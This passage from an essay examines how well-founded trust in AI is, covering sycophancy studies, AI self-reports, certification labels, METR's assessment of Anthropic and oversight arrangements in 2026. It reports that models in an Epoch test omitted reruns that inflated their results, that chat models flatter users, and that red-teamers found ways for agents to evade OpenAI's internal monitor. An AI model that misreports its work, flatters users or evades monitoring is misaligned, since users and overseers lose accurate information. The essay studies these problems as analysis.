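| Diagnoses of growths in the bowel | 73% | 69% | 91% (network) | 51% (tree) |

The bowel result is impressive because the people were specialists. But a different algorithm performed best each time, and on every dataset at least one did worse than the people it was meant to guide. A hospital installing the indicator would have to choose an algorithm before knowing which would perform best. The AI alone also outperformed the person with AI in every row, so people could have got part of the gain by simply following the AI.

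The result for defendants is weaker than it looks. People estimated each defendant's risk from 0 to 100 per cent and lost a point for every percentage point between their estimate and the outcome, which counted as either 0 or 100. If 30 defendants in 100 break their terms, someone who correctly puts every defendant's risk at 30 per cent earns an average of 58 points, while someone who puts it at zero earns 70. The scoring therefore rewards overconfidence. The winning tree earned the same total in all 100 runs, although Henrique and Santos shuffled the cases each time. An algorithm that gave every defendant the same extreme estimate would also earn the same total in every run.

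Nobody saw the indicator's advice when making these decisions, so we don't know whether people would follow it. The indicator also needs prompt and accurate feedback, which is easier to get for a diagnosis that a laboratory can confirm than for a dose taken at home. It is also another AI adviser whose reliability users have to judge.

### Flattery, fluency and warmth

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A developer could therefore gain trust by making answers longer without making them any better.

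Flattery has a similar effect. Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one that was more willing to disagree. Those with the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They still rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

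In their other experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the AI sounded human or machine-like, and they report that the effects of flattery held in both styles. Making an assistant sound more like a machine, as Schneier suggests, may therefore do little good if it still agrees with everything.

Naveed and Fain's results come close to showing that people trust less trustworthy models more. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions and had 200 people each discuss policy topics with one of four versions of it. People rated their trust in the default version at 4.26 out of 5 and in the version that prioritised accuracy at only 3.73, although the accuracy version kept to right answers far better under pressure. They did not trust the most sycophantic version detectably less than the default one, even though it scored only 8.7 per cent under pressure.

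These participants were discussing opinions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, so they had little chance to see which version was more accurate. Naveed and Fain also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a kinder manner might lead people to trust it as much as its accuracy warrants. The four versions scored about the same on general knowledge when nobody pressured them, so the extra warmth did not reduce accuracy on neutral questions.

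People may come to depend on an assistant for how it makes them feel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. By the end of one study, which lasted three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

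In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to avoid flattery. Anthropic accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write, but does not want Claude to encourage dependence that is against their interests. In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI also asks models to express uncertainty and avoid sycophancy, and to support users' ties with other people. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest and a confident wrong answer lowest, with giving no answer ranked between them.

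Such documents are better evidence of what a developer wants than of how its model behaves, though users can hold the developer to them. In Naveed and Fain's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, still agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would have been neutral. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a likely cause is that developers train models partly on users' ratings, and users rate flattery highly.

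### Whether a system can vouch for itself

Confidence scores, explanations and admissions are a system's reports on its own work. How much they help depends on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about doses and gets 80 right. It marks 20 answers as doubtful, and a patient accepts only the 80 unmarked ones.

| Where the doubtful marks fall | Wrong answers among the 80 accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
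|---|---|---|
| On 16 wrong and 4 right answers | 4 | 95% |
| At random | About 16 | About 80% |
| Only on right answers | 20 | 75% |

If the marks are random, the answers the patient accepts are no more accurate than the assistant's answers overall, and the patient rejects about 16 correct ones. The patient may also feel safer after being selective and check less.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of longer self-reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for training AI that beat a strong existing one. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable's method brought no improvement.

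Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. The models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary randomly around an average, the best of ten runs will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above it. The models' working notes showed that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also presented methods based on existing work as new.

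Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The effect on a reader of the write-ups is much the same in each case. The statements were not directly untrue, so checking them one at a time would not have been enough to reveal the problem. Epoch's researchers found it because they could read the models' notes and examine the runs.

A system can also misjudge its work without deliberately exaggerating its results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, describes agents that spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. One recurring fault was poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish, which could lead an agent to report success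 in good faith.

A model may report more accurately on a routine dose than on these hard research tasks, but the causal test applies to both. If an update made the dose assistant worse, its confidence and explanations might not change, because the same faulty model produces them. In that case, a patient who trusted the assistant because of those signals would not notice the decline.

A self-report is better evidence when part of it comes from outside the model. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, distinguishes a language model from the system around it, which stores data, calls tools and carries out actions. That system can record where information came from and run checks before it acts. An assistant can easily generate a statement that it consulted the drug guide, but a log from separate software, showing which page the assistant opened and whether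 the dose fell within the printed range, is harder for the model to get wrong. The nurse who reads the log still has to trust whoever maintains that software, and the guide has to be right.

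## Whether outside assessors and labels make trust better founded

A system's reports on its own work can fail when the system does, so people look for an outside assessment. Researchers run experiments to test whether people trust a product more when it carries a label, and they study certifiers' records to check whether approved products are any good. They usually do the two separately, so the experiments rarely show whether a product deserves its label, and the studies of records rarely show who noticed the approval.

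Whether a seal is accurate and whether people notice it both matter to a patient. If a hospital puts an accurate seal on its dose assistant and patients ignore it, the seal doesn't affect their trust, though it may have helped the hospital choose the assistant. An inaccurate seal that everybody notices is worse, because it misleads thousands of patients at once.

### Whether labels change people's trust

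In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, more so when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well a model performs. This is a problem for the dose assistant, because a patient most needs to know whether the doses are right.

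Later results are less encouraging. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on programs that recommend investments, cites a 2024 study that found no effect of AI certification labels and a 2020 study that proposed a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness below which a label raises trust in a system and above which it adds none. If that holds widely, labels raise trust most in the products that otherwise look least trustworthy, and the makers of those products have the most to gain from getting one.

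According to the same paper, labels might work because people can take in a seal as a cue, with very little effort and without weighing any argument. This is convenient for a busy patient. But someone who reacts this way is responding to the seal's presence, so a strict certifier's seal would presumably have the same effect as a lenient one's.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) tested labels that were only a word. People read about AI in cars described in one of these two ways, then answered questions, including whether such technologies refrain from abusing the information and advantage they have over their users. People who had read "trustworthy" had about 1.2 times the odds of giving a more favourable answer to that question than people who had read "reliable", but the plausible range ran from 0.9 to 1.7, so the word may have made no difference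 to that belief.

Interviews suggest that a label's effect on trust also depends on who reads it. Participants in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) were divided on whether labels showing a model's measured properties could create trust. Some thought the technical figures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. Developers said they already trusted the systems they had built. One participant distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label about a particular model's performance. This distinction is useful because someone who dislikes AI altogether could trust the label without trusting AI any more than before.

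A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that a label helps. A better experiment would vary the quality of the system as well as the label. For some participants, only sound systems would carry the label, while for others it would appear at random. Participants would also need to see how the systems performed, so they could learn whether the label indicated quality. If both groups ended up trusting the label equally, it would be changing their trust without making it better founded.

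### A seal that marked riskier websites

The clearest evidence on whether trust labels are accurate comes from online shopping. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known of the bodies that certified sites as trustworthy. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman concluded that these bodies issued seals without much verification, and that the sites that sought and obtained them were less trustworthy than others.

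Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compares TRUSTe-certified sites with uncertified ones, using a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites and ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites automatically. By SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the rest. An untrustworthy site was therefore about 2.2 times as likely to be certified as a trustworthy one. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and rough site type. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

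Selection explains these figures, which don't imply that certification made any site worse. Dubious shops need something to reassure visitors, so they have more reason to seek a seal than honest shops with good reputations. Edelman (2006) adds that people learn to trust a seal from the many legitimate sites that carry it, and a dubious site can then benefit from that trust by displaying the seal. Certifiers could have prevented this with strict rules, but they had little incentive to write them because they earned a fee only when they approved an applicant.

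How strict a certifier's rules must be depends on which sites apply for its seal. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 websites are dubious, and 5 per cent of sound sites and 15 per cent of dubious ones apply. Suppose also that the certifier passes every sound applicant.

| Dubious applicants refused | Dubious sites among the certified | Dubious sites among the uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 2.7% |
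| Half | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Two thirds | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Nine in ten | 0.9% | 3.1% |

Dubious sites are three times as likely as honest ones to apply for the seal, so the certifier has to refuse two thirds of them just to make sites with the seal as safe as sites without it. If it refused only half, a shopper would still be safer on a site without the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something about its policies, practices or pages first. In the example above, refusing 12 per cent of applicants would be more than enough to exclude every dubious one if the certifier refused the right ones, but we can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether it did. TRUSTe's stronger argument was that its standards concerned privacy and informed choice about personal information.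 SiteAdvisor measured something different, so a site could keep TRUSTe's rules and fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But a shopper who sees a seal with the word "trust" in it is unlikely to assume that it covers only the handling of personal information.

Selection is not inevitable either. BBBOnline, a rival scheme, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman compares it favourably with TRUSTe. Nearly 95 per cent of TRUSTe's sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests, so most shoppers who trusted a certified site were right to. Their trust was appropriate but not warranted, because the seal they relied on did not depend on what they cared about.

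Makers of AI products also choose whether to apply for a label, and from whom, so bad products can be over-represented among applicants. A hospital could avoid this selection problem by requiring every dose assistant it considers to undergo the same examination, although the examination could still miss some bad ones.

### Reporting the evidence instead of a verdict

A seal shows only that a system passed an assessment. In 2025, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, proposed a more detailed alternative, the *Trust Calibration Maturity Model*. It rates how thoroughly an AI system has been analysed in five areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. The ratings accompany the system's performance results and are meant to help users match their trust to the evidence. The team demonstrated the maturity model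 on ChatGPT, for judgements in nuclear science, and on PhaseNet, a set of models for analysing seismic events.

Unlike a single seal, the ratings for the dose assistant might show that pharmacists had tested ordinary doses exhaustively but that nobody had looked at how the assistant handles misspelled drug names or photographs of prescriptions. A nurse could then trust it with typed questions and check its other answers.

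A maturity rating describes the analysis of a system, but readers can easily mistake it for a rating of the system itself. An assistant that researchers had shown beyond doubt to get a third of children's doses wrong would deserve a high rating for performance analysis, even though nobody should use it. The ratings are therefore useful only alongside the results. They also share the difficulty that *Bridging the Communication Gap* records, since a patient may not want to read five ratings before taking a tablet. The more likely readers are hospital pharmacists and purchasing managers, who decide on behalf of many patients and have time to ask what a low rating means. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the ratings make these readers' trust more accurate.

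### An assessor inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, examines advanced AI models and the companies that make them. In autumn 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This matters because AI that greatly accelerates AI research could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone can prepare for them, and outsiders cannot observe the research.

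METR's access was unusually good. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models, and METR used them mostly for data analysis.

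The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
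| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR said the figure may be lower when other developers' models are included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

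Much of this caution did not reach the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks and had a wide range. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. An assessor's verdict can therefore change beliefs, at least among people who follow the subject, even when most of the evidence is missing.

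For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR disclosed that it could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

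The reason Anthropic gave is believable. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help its rivals, and people who fear rapid progress might not want that account to circulate either. Secrecy also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. Access does not seem to require such secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

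### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic published its own risk report in August, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though so far by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall acceleration above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

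The numerical dispute is tiny, since no estimate of this kind can separate 1.97 from 2. But someone who read only the public sentence might have imagined 1.2 or 1.5, and could not have discovered from it that Anthropic's own researchers took a higher figure seriously. An outside assessor can correct this sort of impression even without finding a false statement.

The disagreement mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of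 progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it conceded the point only in part. It is unclear whether METR's review hastened the announcement.

Anthropic argued in a February report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support this claim. The staff survey behind the claim was small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

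Readers of these reviews learn a good deal, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, by METR's own description, often had more than one plausible meaning. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved, but not all, endorsed the headline judgement. Readers also have to trust that Anthropic showed METR a fair sample. METR could at least disclose that material it had seen was redacted, but if an employee never mentioned an important experiment, METR would have had nothing to disclose.

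According to METR, companies it has worked with provide access and tokens, and a company that disliked its findings could stop. The published criticisms suggest that this has not silenced METR, but both reviews agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. If the risk really was low, a timid assessor would have reached the same verdict as a rigorous one, so we cannot tell from these cases which kind METR is.

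### What the rules required in late 2026

METR was at Anthropic with the company's permission. Most of the arrangements governments had made by the end of 2026 left developers to decide whether to let outside assessors in.

The most prominent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

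This resembles organised distrust in design, with each layer watching another, but the accord created no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms in similar words. The third layer has knowledge but lacks the legal power over companies that Knowles and Richards want auditors to have.

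The US government also examines models itself. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that allow it to test models before and after release. A government laboratory does not need a developer's fee, which removes one source of bias. But the public may not be able to see its standards. In August, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting the most advanced models and would share the details only with selected companies. If a model passed, a patient would know that the government had approved it but not what standards it had met.

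| Arrangement | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September 2026) | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses each company's controls | Who qualifies, and what happens if a company does nothing |
| US federal testing agreements | Government tests before and after release | What a model has to do to pass |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Large developers publish how they use outside assessors | Whether they use any |
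| Paris Call (November 2026) | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common limits on risk |
| UK assurance roadmap (2025) | Support for a profession of AI assessors | Any duty on developers to hire them |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is legally binding, but its requirements on outside assessment are modest. A large developer must publish a framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when it releases a new model it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. In 2024 the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required yearly third-party audits. New York's governor signed a law similar to California's, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. This kind of disclosure at least lets customers see when a developer used no outside evaluator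 and take that into account.

As of 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, addresses a different problem, that there may be too few competent assessors for anyone to require their services. It proposes a voluntary code of ethics for the profession, work on the skills assessors need and the information developers should give them, and an £11 million fund for new methods. This is slower than passing a law, but a law that required audits before there were enough competent auditors would mostly create demand for lenient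 ones.

### Who pays the assessor

Edelman's certifiers earned nothing by refusing a seal, and a commercial AI auditor whose client is the developer has a similar incentive to approve. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors re-measure some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

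This is probably the best evidence that assessors' verdicts depend on who pays them, and that accurate verdicts can change what the assessed party does. The same design could work for dose assistants. Every developer would pay into a fund, a regulator would pick the assessor, and a second assessor would repeat some of the tests. Pharmacists can agree on the right answers, so the second assessor would have a definite standard for checking the first assessor's results.

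Having a regulator check assessors' work and control their pay would work less well for the question METR studied than for factory emissions. Emissions can be measured again, but two careful assessors might interpret Anthropic's internal data differently, so a regulator could not easily tell carelessness from honest disagreement. If the regulator controls their pay, assessors also depend on the government, which may have views about which companies should pass.

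METR avoids the problem by refusing payment, but it still depends on companies for access, and its approach is hard to expand. Studying one question at one company took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's work. Repeating that once for each of the accord's six signatories would take one expert more than three years, and there are thousands of minor AI products that no non-profit will ever look at.

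### What the assessor may see and report

Assessors with more access find more faults. For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that, when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. No label or questionnaire could have uncovered that gap. OpenAI reported in October that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

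Legislators could give assessors a right to such access. Companies would object that each additional person with access could leak trade secrets or model weights. The objection has some merit, because the information that would best support a verdict is often what competitors most want. As a compromise, a second body, bound to secrecy, could read the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the first assessor's conclusions. A government laboratory could have done this for METR's November report. The public still wouldn't see the redacted evidence, but it would no longer have to rely on one assessor's interpretation.

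Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

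Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The disagreement may affect assessments even before it is resolved, because an employee at any developer who is unsure what it is safe to tell an assessor will probably say less. METR's work at Anthropic included about fifteen interviews, and their value depended on how freely people spoke. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by writing down in advance what staff may share with an assessor, and with whose approval. The law helps only somewhat. California's law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act on it, but it does not include private assessors among those recipients.

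### Who counts as an assessor

The accord requires an independent assessment but does not define one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, argues that this is the accord's main weakness because two developers could both comply through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and would gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but the argument is still a good one. A firm might help design a developer's safety controls and then be hired to judge them. It might also agree to a narrow examination, and customers could mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole system, as shoppers did with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

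Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties, publish their methods, have their work independently reviewed, and state in their reports what they left out. Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, takes a looser approach, sorting assessments by how open-ended they are and how independent the assessor is, because different purposes call for different kinds. For example, an internal team looking for unexpected faults does not need the independence of an auditor whose report will reassure the public.

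Requiring qualifications can also keep useful people out. Accreditation suits work with settled methods, like checking whether a company follows its own security rules. When METR tried to measure how much AI accelerates AI research, nobody had a settled method for doing so, and a rule that only accredited firms could enter a laboratory might have excluded the researchers best able to try. Desai concedes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have expertise the other lacks, and warns that a process too expensive for small developers would leave gaps in the market. It would probably also favour the large companies that can afford it, whatever the quality of their products.

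Standards also need to account for changes to a system over time. Desai welcomes a new scheme from two American bodies, the AICPA and AIUC, that combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. If an update introduced a fault at a random time and the next test were certain to catch it, the fault would last about six and a half weeks on average. That is much better than a certificate that nobody revisits, but it is still a long time for a dose assistant that answers thousands of questions a day, and the hospital's pharmacists would have to keep checking answers between tests.
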